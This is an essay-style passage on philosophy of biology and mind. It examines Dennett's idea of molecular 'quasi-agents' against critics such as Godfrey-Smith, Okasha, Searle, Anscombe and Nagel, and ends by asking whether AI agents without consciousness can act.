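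Searle could object that meaning has to be derived from somebody who has it, as the French sentence gets its meaning from French speakers. Natural selection doesn't mean anything, and Dennett himself says that Mother Nature is nobody, so it had no meaning to pass on. This is a fair objection to the word "derived". Dennett can reply that minds did come from processes without minds, and that any meaning we have must have arisen during that development.

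That is surely right, but, like his argument from ancestry, it doesn't show that the first molecules had any purposes.

### "Darwinian paranoia"

Biologists often write about selfish genes and evolutionary arms races. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks we should distrust the psychological pull of this sort of language. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he used Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He listed selfish genes alongside stories of demonic possession and Freud's superego.

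Dennett's review, "Homunculi Rule", appears in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of three reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies. Dennett admires most of Godfrey-Smith's book. He agrees that agent talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical, but considers this "a feature, not a bug", since a Darwinian shouldn't expect a sharp line between real agents and as-if ones. He had expected to find many biologists misled by agent talk, but found none. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith uses such talk himself, writing that one way of "dealing with this problem" is for one member of a group to prevent the others from reproducing.

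Godfrey-Smith concedes the point about "problem" but regards "prevent" as ordinary causal language. He objects to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents that last while their material comes and goes. He therefore rejects Dennett's claim that "Cui bono?" ("who benefits?") is central to all evolutionary thinking. He has nothing against adaptation or optimality. He also admits that he has not tallied the good and bad results of agent talk, which he would need to do to show that it does more harm than good in practice.

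He does give one example of how it can mislead, from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some organisms make a chemical that helps their neighbours. Gene versions A and B, which sit at different places in the genome, make it in different ways. An organism with both dies because the two processes interfere. The A-producers live next to B-producers, while organisms that make nothing live among themselves. Suppose making the chemical lowers an organism's fitness by 1 unit and receiving a neighbour's chemical raises it by 3. Every producer then gains 2 and the others gain 0, so both A and B spread, although A never helps a carrier of A and B never helps a carrier of B.

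Someone who thinks altruism survives only where a selfish gene is helping its own copies would expect it to die out here. According to Godfrey-Smith, calling A and B partners who trade favours adds nothing true to the fact that they live side by side and each benefits the other.

A careful user of agent talk could still have got this right by asking what A gains from living next to B. David Queller, another of the reviewers, makes a similar point about the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria in one copy and causes disease in two. Anyone who doesn't know this will reason badly about the gene's strategy, but their equations will also be wrong. So the example of A and B shows only that agent talk can tempt us into a bad assumption.

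Dennett and Godfrey-Smith also disagree about what a gene is. Dennett thinks of genes as information, like poems, which can pass from paper to memory to radio. He imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer mixes the sequences as reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Both philosophers agree that the baby is Herb and Alice's. Dennett concludes that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith replies that genes are strands of nucleotides, and that a task can involve an information-processing machine without being informational itself.

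Dennett's quasi-agents are macromolecules that float in a medium and bump into things, which information can't do. In Spiegelman's tubes, hardly any strand lasted from the first transfer to the 74th, but part of the sequence did. If the agent is whatever persists through all the copying, it is that sequence information rather than a molecule.

### Which agent, and why?

The philosopher Samir Okasha has probably done the most to clarify what biologists might mean by "agent". In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he distinguishes four concepts of agency, which the table applies to a thermostat, the enzyme that copies Qβ, and a bacterium.

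| Kind of agent | What it takes | Thermostat | Qβ replicase | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | It does something, and the immediate cause is inside it | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Intelligent (from AI) | It senses its surroundings and responds flexibly | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Rational (from economics) | Its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising something | Doubtful | Too easily | Disputed |
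| Intentional (from philosophy) | Beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does | No | No | No |

One requirement of the economists' concept is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Oddly, the enzyme can't fail this requirement if we infer its preferences from how efficiently it copies each kind of RNA, because efficiencies are numbers and can always be ranked consistently. Acid has consistent preferences among metals for the same reason. Economists can leave psychology out of the definition only because they already know that their subject chooses.

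Okasha has since separated two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some philosophers want to say what is special about organisms, and mean that they really are agents. The concept from AI comes closest to what they need, but it also covers cells, immune systems and thermostats, and Okasha suspects that these philosophers are looking for autonomy instead. Others treat organisms as if they were agents to work out why their behaviour evolved. The intentional concept suits this second purpose, as a useful fiction. Dennett seems to mix the two. He writes that macromolecules perform actions, which implies that they really are agents, but he defends this with the intentional stance, which only requires treating them as if they were.

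Okasha also separates treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, as Dennett does with Mother Nature. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating natural selection as one often causes confusion. Treating an organism as an agent still requires "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal. In some flowering plants, for instance, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile. That helps these genes, which pass to the next generation through seeds and not pollen, but it can't be a goal of the plant. Here it is better to treat the mitochondrial genes as the agents.

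Okasha finds that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour, so the only reason to call them agents is that they have adaptations. Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which genes count as agents. Some fire ant workers kill queens that lack a gene version the workers carry. We could attribute the killing to the gene, as a way of eliminating its rival, or to the worker, since it takes a whole ant to smell the difference and attack. And a gene seems to have unity of purpose only because we credit it with a single purpose, to outcompete its rivals.

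This complaint applies even more to the ribozyme QT45. It has one selected ability, so its traits can't conflict. Unity of purpose has some meaning for the whole virus, because its several genes all serve its multiplication. That unity breaks down if a shortened strand appears in the same cell and ties up the replicase, because the strand then multiplies while reducing the virus's own multiplication.

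The biologist Andy Gardner thinks Okasha worries too much about whether the description is accurate. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) points out that scientists constantly credit things with features they lack. Physicists use point masses, and ecologists who study population cycles treat the number of rabbits as a complex number. He judges such fictions by whether they yield testable predictions. The agent concept helps because people are good at reasoning about agents, and because a trait can have a best value only relative to somebody's goal.

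Gardner's standard doesn't always identify a single agent. In a group of clones, treating each individual as an agent gives the same predictions as treating the whole group as a single agent, and he regards both as valid. He also insists that an agent gene is a physical piece of DNA, not a type of gene found in many bodies. Otherwise it would make no sense to say that the genes you got from your father have different interests from those you got from your mother. On this point he is closer to Godfrey-Smith's view of genes as strands than to Dennett's view of them as information.

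### A concept without a research programme?

Some writers go much further than Dennett. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that agency is inherent in living things. It draws on the historian Jessica Riskin, who describes how scientists since the 17th century have credited the activity of organisms either to a divine engineer or to the mechanics of their parts. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientifically respectable account of agency must give it a place among causes and show that explanations need it.

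In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) argue that explanations in biology don't need agency, except for people and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems. Signalling molecules and feedback between cells explain how a wound heals, and natural selection explains why healing works so well. Adding that the body has the goal of healing doesn't help explain why the wound heals or predict when healing will fail.

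They also think behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. A common proposal is that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. But animals reach death in this way, and no one calls death their goal. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose and switches to lactose, we can say it makes a decision. But a heated fluid also switches between stable patterns of flow, and we don't say it decides anything.

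Their most damaging point for Dennett is that the gradual evolution of agency gives us no reason to find a little of it in the earliest forms of life. Flight also evolved in small steps, but it would be silly to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. Dennett could reply that this is why he wrote "quasi". But a name for a precursor is useful only if it picks out something that later forms inherited and built on, as birds did with feathers. Selective copying might be such a thing, but Dennett would have to show how it led to the control of behaviour.

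DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that we see agency in simple organisms because we see it everywhere. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and most viewers described characters with intentions. DiFrisco and Gawne treat this as an illusion, because the shapes have no intentions.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that the viewers were not so wrong, because the people who made the film were agents and they were behind the movements. He adds that if simple particles moved like that by themselves, we would be right to look for sensors and feedback inside them.

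Ball agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that agency is not an alternative to mechanisms or natural selection, but he thinks they mistake a phenomenon for a theory. Agency, in his view, is something to be explained, as photosynthesis is. Nobody asks what photosynthesis explains that light absorption and electron transfer don't. Saying that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't tell us how a particular chase will go, or whether a tired fox with cubs will chase a hare at all. Ball wants a theory of how organisms weigh such things and decide what to do.

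This is convincing about foxes, but Ball extends it to the phage, whose approach to a bacterium he calls "no less a pursuit with a goal". Phages can't swim. They drift until they bump into a bacterium, and any appearance of pursuit is the viewer's interpretation. Dennett was more careful when he called our molecular ancestors "undeniably passive". All a phage has is a selective way of attaching and multiplying once it arrives. Ball's questions about how an organism weighs its options don't apply to it.

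### Moving the thing somewhere else

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, try to avoid both the fear of goals and the habit of finding them everywhere. They note that Dennett's essay with Michael Levin sounds more realist about goals than his theory of stances suggests. They ask separately whether a thing could have goals and whether it helps to talk as if it did. The heart can't keep itself going and is a poor candidate for having goals, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is a good explanation for many purposes. Such shortcuts can also mislead biologists, who once believed that worker bees exist to serve the queen, although the workers collectively control her.

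One proposed thought experiment for deciding whether a thing could have goals is to imagine moving it to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can keep going and multiply there, it is a candidate. If it has to fit into a particular spot in a larger system, any goals belong to the system. A human gene fails, because the cell copies it only as part of a chromosome. Retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that can spread copies of themselves around a genome, pass if they carry the genes for the proteins that do the copying. Those without such genes pass only where others supply the proteins.

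Bourrat and Barron's test is easy to apply to Qβ, though they don't discuss it. Viral RNA that enters a bacterium doesn't need to reach a particular spot to be copied. The ribosomes read it, the replicase forms, and copying begins, so the virus is a candidate inside a cell. The shortened RNA, like a retrotransposon that can't make its own proteins, qualifies only where replicase is already present. QT45 doesn't yet qualify in any environment, because it can't complete a cycle of copying without a chemist's help.

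Dennett's first macromolecules would pass Bourrat and Barron's test if they were as he describes them, since they could build and shed copies anywhere in a medium that held the right materials. Bourrat and Barron would still call them only candidates for having goals. The two deliberately leave open what else having a goal requires, in particular whether a thing must be able to represent the goal in some way.

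## What it means that nobody is home

Dennett says that nobody is home in a molecule, but the clearest illustration of what that might mean comes earlier in *Kinds of Minds*. Some machines read books aloud to blind people. They turn print into speech without understanding any of it, so when the text contains the word "you", Dennett writes, it "passes right through them" and addresses whoever is listening (p. 8). The listener has something that the machine lacks, and it could be any of three things:

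- Awareness of reasons: knowing why it does what it does.
- Representation of a goal: having something inside it that stands for an outcome and steers it there.
- Experience: feeling anything at all.

### Dogs, robots and flatworms

A creature with a mind can still be unaware of its reasons, as the dog mothers that won't mate with their sons are. Reviewing Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees that we digest meals and tighten the right muscles to grasp a doorknob for reasons that aren't our own.

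A system can also do something complicated without representing it. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, recalls Maja Mataric showing a videotape of her robots moving through a laboratory together. "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing," she said. A robot can flock without representing a flock, by staying near the others and not bumping into them.

Conversely, something might represent a goal and have no experiences. In Challenger's *Cognition all the way down* (2023), an interview with Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin, Levin describes his group's work on planarians, flatworms that regrow whatever you cut off. An electrical pattern across a worm's cells marks how many heads it should have and where they should go. Levin's group used drugs to change this pattern so that it marked two heads. The worm still had one head, but when the researchers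 cut off its head and tail, the middle piece grew a head at each end. When they cut up the two-headed worm, the pieces also grew into two-headed worms, although the researchers had not changed its genes.

Levin calls the pattern a memory of a body that doesn't exist yet. "Memory" may be too grand a word, but the pattern works like a thermostat dial. You can change it without changing anything else, and the system then corrects itself towards a different result. The RNA of the virus Qβ is a less convincing case because, although a change in its coat gene changes the coat, nothing compares the finished coat with the gene and corrects any difference.

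| Case | Aware of its reasons? | Represents the goal? | Has experiences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ribozyme QT45 | No | No | No |
| A flocking robot | No | No | Presumably not |
| A piece of flatworm | No | Arguably | Probably not |
| A dog avoiding her son | No | Not the goal of avoiding inbreeding | Almost certainly |
| A person turning on a light to see | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dennett is right that molecules are unaware of their reasons, but only because they aren't aware of anything. Whether something that lacks all three can act is a harder question.

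### Butter and margarine

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic argument that only something that knows what it is doing can act intentionally. In *Intention* (1957), she identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. You can reject the question by saying you didn't know you were doing that. If you are sawing Smith's plank without knowing it is his, you are intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

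Anscombe adds that you know what you are doing without observation, so you don't have to watch your arm move to work out that you are sawing. To show how unusual this knowledge is, she describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong, while the man's list is fine and his mistake is in what he did. An agent's knowledge of his action is like the shopper's list, because it sets the standard for the action rather than reporting on it.

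In Anscombe's example, a shopper uses a list to decide what to buy, while a detective following him lists what he buys. A strand of RNA has no list like the shopper's. Dennett does have a standard for it, the wild type, but a miscopied strand that does better than the others becomes the new wild type. The standard changes to match what happened, just as the detective corrects his list to match what the shopper bought. If the shopper also corrected his list this way, no purchase would count as a mistake for long.

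Davidson thought Anscombe asked for too much. He describes a man who writes heavily on a pad to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies, although he doesn't know that he is.

The carbon-copy case is a good counterexample to the claim that you must know everything you are intentionally doing. It gives much less support to the idea that a molecule can act, because the man knows that he is writing and what he is trying to achieve by pressing so hard. A defender of Anscombe can fall back on the weaker claim that an agent must know what it is doing under some description, which the case doesn't refute.

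The knower doesn't need to be able to talk, though. Anscombe allows that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it can't express. Like Davidson's account, hers is about intentional action, so it counts against molecular agency only if there is no simpler kind of action.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle would deny that molecules have any goals, even simple ones. According to the connection principle, which he defends in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, an unconscious state can be an intentional state only if it is the sort of thing that could become conscious. His argument goes roughly as follows:

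1. An intentional state presents its object in a particular way. Wanting water is different from wanting H₂O, even though they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about behaviour or neurons can't settle which way that is. Someone who wants water and someone who wants H₂O may reach for the same glass.
3. While you are sound asleep, your belief that Paris is in France consists of nothing but facts about neurons.
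4. So it can be a belief about Paris, presented in that way, only because those neurons are able to produce a conscious thought about Paris.

Many things in your head fail Searle's test. The fatty sheath around your nerve fibres, for example, helps you think, but it could never become a conscious thought, so Searle counts it as only biological.

Searle treats apparent purposes in nature the same way. Instead of saying that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to survive, he says that a growth hormone makes the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Neither statement includes a purpose. We can describe Qβ in the same way. Its replicase binds some RNA better than other RNA, and viruses with such an enzyme leave more descendants. Dennett would accept both statements and say that together they give the reason for the enzyme's selectivity, while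 Searle would say that they make talk of a reason unnecessary.

The second step is the weakest. Dennett would reject it for the same reason he sees no deeper fact about whether Jones is thinking of horses or schmorses. It is also unclear why the ability to produce a conscious thought should give neurons their meaning when the ability to guide behaviour can't.

Even if the connection principle is true, it concerns intentional states, and some accounts of action don't require any. On Burge's account, a paramecium acts without representing where it is going. The principle would rule out saying that the paramecium literally wants to get there, but not that it acts.

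### A card and a slot

In 1988, a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a badly vented water heater. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures, but she couldn't recognise her husband by sight or identify the simplest geometric figures (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*).

When an investigator held up a pencil, DF could tell that it was yellow, but her guesses about which way it was pointing were no better than chance, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision*. When she then asked to see it and reached out, her hand turned to the correct angle on the way.

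The researchers then tested DF with a slot in an upright disc, which they set at random angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes Milner's first study, in which DF's reports of the slot's angle had little or no relation to the real angle. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card into the slot from an arm's length away. Video recordings showed her hand beginning to turn the correct way as soon as it started moving.

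Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, tested whether she saw the slot's angle and just couldn't describe it. They asked her to keep her arm still and turn a hand-held plaque to match the slot, which required no words. She couldn't do it, but she posted the same plaque through the slot accurately.

She showed a similar split with rectangular blocks that had the same surface area but different widths. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap had essentially no relation to the width, but when she reached to pick the block up, the gap adjusted to the width before she touched it. Whitwell and colleagues report that she lost this ability if the researchers took the block away and she waited two seconds before showing how she would have picked it up. Healthy people can still match the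 gap to the width after 30 seconds.

Goodale and Milner explained all this with two pathways in the brain, a dorsal stream that guides movement and a ventral stream that produces what we consciously see. DF's ventral stream was badly damaged. Later researchers found several problems with using her case this way:

- Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her early results with those of 20 new volunteers of her age. Her posting was slightly but significantly worse than theirs. The Psychologist quotes their conclusion that DF's case on its own "does not provide firm grounds" for the division between perception and action.
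- Thomas Schenk used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to touch, and DF's grip no longer matched its width. He argued in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012) that she had been relying on what her fingers felt. Whitwell and colleagues reply that closing your hand on thin air is a pantomime of grasping, and that DF couldn't act out a width she had never perceived.
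- Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014) had her point at targets off to the side, with each hand and on both sides. She did badly throughout, which suggests that her dorsal stream is damaged too.

These are good reasons not to base a theory of two pathways on one woman, but they do less to change the finding that matters here. Himmelbach's own comparison confirmed that the gap between what DF could do and what she could report was far larger than in healthy people, and Schenk's objection is about grasping blocks, not posting cards.

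But DF was conscious the whole time. She knew that she was posting a card and why, and was unaware only of one fact that was guiding her hand. Her case shows that an action doesn't need conscious guidance in every detail, but we still don't know whether something with no awareness at all could act.

Anscombe could accept all of this. DF posted the card intentionally, and she turned her wrist to 40 degrees without knowing it, much as you might saw a plank without knowing it is Smith's. Searle has to say either that the information about the angle was the kind that can become conscious and her injury blocked it, or that it was never mental, only neural activity. In the second case, precise and flexible steering doesn't require anything mental, which is roughly what Dennett thinks about simple agents.

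### No one home upstairs

Dennett spent much of his career arguing that there is no person inside the head who views what the brain perceives, and no place in the brain where such a viewer would sit. He called that place the "Cartesian Theater", after Descartes. DF's case makes it tempting to imagine an inner viewer who learns about colours but not about angles.

In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett imagines walking into a room papered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe. You see at once that they are all Marilyns, even though your eyes can't distinguish the ones at the edge of your view from Marilyn-shaped blobs. Dennett claims that your brain jumps to the conclusion that the rest are the same, without painting in the missing Marilyns for anyone to look at. He acknowledges that experiments could prove him wrong.

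The phrase "nobody home" is awkward for Dennett. If it means that the molecule has no inner observer, then nobody is home in you either. He recoils from molecules that are so busy with no one in charge, but by his own account the same is true of your brain.

Dennett has to mean something else by "nobody home", and the most plausible reading is that the phrase describes how a system is organised. His teacher Gilbert Ryle wrote about a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of those work together. Similarly, somebody being home could just consist in a whole system remembering, weighing reasons and answering questions about itself. In this sense, somebody is home in a person but not in a molecule. Being home would then be a matter of degree, and an octopus or a spider might qualify in part.

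### Smaller and stupider

Dennett still has to explain how a brain with no one in charge can be clever. An inner viewer wouldn't help, because we would then need to explain how that viewer sees and thinks, presumably with a smaller viewer inside him. Dennett's solution in *Brainstorms* (1978) was to keep the little people, or homunculi, but make each one stupider than the whole brain.

Dennett took the method from AI programmers. To make a computer understand questions in English, they divide the job among parts that evaluate, remember, discriminate and so on, as if each were a clerk with a task. They then split each clerk into several less clever ones, and repeat this until the clerks only have to do things like picking the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them.

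The job at the lowest level, picking the larger of two numbers, takes very little intelligence. In binary, 13 is 1101 and 11 is 1011. A machine can find the larger by comparing their digits from the left until two differ. Both begin with 1, but in the second place 13 has a 1 and 11 has a 0, so 13 is larger. A few switches can do each comparison, and none of them has to know what a number is.

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett applies this to the body. Each cell is a "tiny agent" that is about as mindless as a virus, and he says scientists know of no way to make a real person except by putting enough of these "dumb homunculi" together (p. 23).

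This is a strong argument that a mind can consist of mindless parts, but it isn't an argument that the parts are agents. The method works because the parts at the bottom lack what the whole has. If parts that understand nothing can add up to something that understands English, then parts that never act can presumably add up to something that acts. Dennett says we consist of macromolecules, and that would be true whether those molecules performed actions or merely had effects.

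Dennett could answer that switches can't lead to conversation in a single step, and that there must be simple agents somewhere in between. That seems right, but the simplest agents could be cells, or networks of enzymes inside cells. The argument doesn't show that a single molecule can be an agent.

### Red stripes

Nagel thinks the method leaves out experience altogether. Dennett compares consciousness to the desktop on a computer screen. The folders are convenient for the user, but nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. He says that what seems to be a private show of colours and sounds is likewise a simplified version of what your neurons are doing, a "user-illusion".

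When Nagel looks at the American flag, it seems to him that there are red stripes in his visual field. As he understands Dennett, these stripes are no more real than Santa Claus, and the brain only has a belief about them, as a child has a belief about Santa. Nagel objects that every illusion is itself an experience, so even if you're wrong about whether there is a flag in front of you, you can't be wrong about whether anything seems red to you. He thinks Dennett denies something "glaringly obvious" because it doesn't fit with materialism.

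The philosopher Ned Block made a related objection in 1978. He imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and simple instructions, so that for an hour they would pass signals to one another as the neurons in your brain do, and together control an artificial body. The body might behave just as you do, but most people find it very hard to believe that the nation of China as a whole would feel a pain in the body's foot.

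Dennett would reply that this only shows how hard it is to imagine a billion parts working together, and that a brain would look just as unpromising if you could walk around inside it. That is a reasonable answer to Block, but it doesn't fully answer Nagel. You can divide the job of remembering a name into smaller jobs, but it isn't clear that feeling a pain is a job, or what a smaller part of it would be. Dennett thinks that explaining everything you do, including your firm belief that there is more to explain, would leave nothing out. Nagel thinks it would leave out the pain, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other very much.

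The dispute matters less for agency, because steering, choosing and correcting mistakes are jobs that divide into smaller ones. Dennett calls mindless scraps of molecular machinery the basis of all the agency, "and hence meaning, and hence consciousness, in the world" (p. 22). Nagel can object to the step to consciousness while accepting that the machinery explains much of what we do.

### What could a neuron want?

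Dennett later decided that he had portrayed neurons as too obedient. He announced this change of mind in *Competition in the brain* (2008), though people often date it to *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He still held there that a machine could replace a neuron, but he regretted picturing the brain as a well-run committee.

Dennett says computers keep needs and work almost entirely separate, so every circuit gets all the power it requires, however well it performs. Most cells in the body are similarly provided for, like sterile worker ants. But neurons have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and those that connect well with others and help shape what the brain does thrive. Dennett calls them "selfish neurons", a phrase from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. He doesn't think they feel anything: "If individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot."

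Two other writers influenced the later version of this view. The biologist Tecumseh Fitch had argued that living cells have "nano-intentionality", a tiny form of aboutness. A cell rearranges its own molecules to cope with new circumstances, which a transistor can't do. According to the blog Conscious Entities, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon helped persuade Dennett that neurons' metabolism and life cycle matter to how they work.

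*The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) describes some of the biology that makes neurons look less like switches. Neurons can pass signals through direct links called gap junctions, release chemicals that affect a whole circuit at once, and send each other RNA that may change even cells that aren't firing.

They also quote a sentence from Dennett's 2017 book that is hard to reconcile with what he said about molecules. He writes that the simplest moving parts inside neurons, such as motor proteins, "really are motiveless automata", like the marching broomsticks in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Motor proteins are macromolecules that haul cargo around the cell. If they have no motives, it is strange that a strand of RNA had "purposive hustle and bustle" three billion years earlier. Perhaps Dennett would say that free-floating replicators competed, as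 neurons do, while the molecules in a cell no longer compete and instead serve the cell. But then competition would make something an agent, and the shortened Qβ RNA competed fiercely even though an enzyme did all the copying.

Gessell and De Brigard raise a different problem. Dennett's original method starts with an ability such as memory and divides it into parts that store and parts that retrieve. If neurons have their own interests, we can also start with them and work upwards, but there is no guarantee that the two analyses will match. A network might predict some property that matters to its cells but appears nowhere in our best account of memory. In that case we would consist of little agents, as Dennett says, but we couldn't explain our minds by listing what those agents do.

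### Does caring need caring parts?

The abstract *Desire homuncularism* extends Dennett's late view by proposing that only things whose parts care can really care. It contrasts a typical company with a club of volunteers. The company still aims at profit after an employee is replaced, but replacing a member shifts the club's aims a little, because they are made out of what its members want. The abstract suggests that our own desires are like the club's aims.

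In 1978 Dennett showed how clever things could consist of stupid ones. The attractive idea that caring things must consist of caring parts reverses that argument and brings back the regress he had escaped. If neurons care, do their proteins care too? If they don't, then caring can arise from parts that don't care, at least inside a cell, and we need some reason why it couldn't also happen at higher levels.

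Deacon thinks purpose begins with the sort of arrangement in which two chemical processes keep each other from running down, as each would alone. In the first process he describes, molecules speed up each other's production until they run out of materials or drift apart. In the second, by-products of that reaction join to form a shell. When the two processes occur together, the shell traps the molecules before they can disperse. If it breaks, the molecules start reacting again and produce the material for another shell. None of them has to care about anything or be a template that others copy.

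Dennett and Levin's *Cognition all the way down* (2020) takes small agents seriously but doesn't settle where they begin. It compares cautious biologists to the behaviourists, who wouldn't let psychologists mention beliefs or hopes, and quotes the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser's question to B. F. Skinner: "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" The agendas Dennett and Levin describe can be unthinking, and SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that they are careful not to call simple organisms conscious.

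In this essay, simple agents differ from complex ones in the size of their goals. Mind Matters (2020) quotes a passage that puts a single cell's goals at "roughly the size of one cell". Cells can join into networks that pursue bigger goals that no single cell has, such as building a face. In the interview with Challenger, Levin gives the example of a tadpole whose eyes and nostrils his group had moved to the wrong places. It still grew into a largely normal frog, because the parts took new routes to get where they belonged.

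So the essay's scheme starts with cells, despite the "all the way down" in its title. But its examples of things that biologists are too shy to call agents include genes and antibodies, which are molecules. Three years after calling motor proteins motiveless, Dennett was encouraging biologists to say that antibodies seek things.

### The "only possible ground"

Dennett writes that molecular agency is the "only possible ground" from which our own kind of agency could grow. He argues for this mostly by ruling out dualism and vitalism. Ruling them out implies that minds consist only of mindless parts, but it doesn't establish which mindless parts.

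Nagel thinks that if consciousness is real, the theory of evolution may have to include nonphysical factors to explain it. If so, molecules would be at most part of the basis of consciousness. He doesn't say what these factors would be, so his suggestion is difficult to assess.

Deacon's proposal is a more serious test because it uses only ordinary chemistry. If he is right, the first purposes belonged to a pair of processes that kept each other going, and molecules that carry copyable sequences could have come later. Nobody knows whether life on Earth began that way, but the word "possible" is wrong if purposes could have begun that way.

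Just before the passage on agency, Dennett points out that the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a self-replicating robot was possible, with a design that anticipated many features of DNA and RNA (p. 20). Perhaps without noticing, Dennett thereby gives an example that could be made of quite different materials. The way the parts are organised would then be what matters, and macromolecules would be one case of it.

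Dennett could defend the word "only" by tracing any robot we build back through us to the molecules we evolved from. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he calls Alan Turing a twig on the tree of life and counts Turing's machines as indirect products of evolution, like beaver dams. But the Brooklyn Bridge can be traced back the same way, so this ancestry doesn't show whether agency had to pass through molecules that act. Dropping "only" fits better with Dennett's 2008 question of why silicon should be any less suitable for caring than organic molecules.

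## Whether artificial systems without consciousness can act

If agency could have begun without macromolecules, machines might also have it. The ribozyme QT45 has no experiences, no internal representation of a goal and no knowledge of reasons. A program that books flights may have no experiences either, but it contains a representation of the requested flight that affects what it does next.

Many people would still say that the program doesn't really do anything. Their reasoning might go like this:

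1. Anything that acts has intentions.
2. Anything that has intentions is conscious.
3. Today's AI systems are not conscious.
4. Therefore, today's AI systems do not act.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that AI systems act has to reject one of the first three statements.

The first premise extends Davidson's view of persons to everything else. The second resembles Searle's connection principle and, like it, must allow for people who are asleep, so "conscious" means "capable of consciousness" in both the second and third premises.

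Philosophers and scientists disagree about the third premise. Freire, Nahon and colleagues review the main positions in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a machine could have it whatever it is made of. Searle thinks consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on the causal powers of physical mechanisms, so running the right program isn't enough. In a 2020 survey, about 82 per cent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 per cent that one would exist by 2034, and 70 per cent by 2100.

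Both surveys asked about older systems than today's, and polling opinion can't settle the matter anyway. But we can assume the third premise is true and ask whether the conclusion follows. By the same reasoning, bacteria don't act if they aren't conscious. Anyone who agrees with Burge that a paramecium acts without being conscious must reject one of the first two premises.

### What an AI agent does

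Most systems now called AI agents are built around a large language model, a program that continues a text. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), by Barandiaran and Almendros, explains how one such model, GPT-3, works. The model turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through 96 blocks of calculations. It then scores each of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks one of the high-scoring tokens at random, favoring higher scores. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process.

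The model begins with random numbers and learns from examples. Its first guess for the word after "Elephants don't play" might be "purple". If the next word in the example is "chess", an algorithm slightly adjusts every number in the model to make "chess" more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, developers train the model further, often by having people rate its answers and making answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

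A language model by itself only produces text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent also needs a "harness", ordinary computer code that calls the model and uses its output. Suppose an agent has to fix a faulty program. The harness sends the model the task and the error message, and the model writes a command. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, and this repeats until the program works, without a person guiding each step. In late 2026, such agents browse the web, write and run code, interact with other agents, and assist people in medicine, logistics and finance.

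The textbook defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt in response to feedback. This definition is sensible for engineers, but it can't show that the systems act, because it uses the word "actions" without explaining what counts as one.

### Action without intentions

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the first premise. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they set three requirements for an agent, which Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise:

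- Interactivity: the system affects its environment, and the environment affects it.
- Autonomy: it can work without direct control from outside.
- Adaptability: it can learn from past interactions and change its behaviour.

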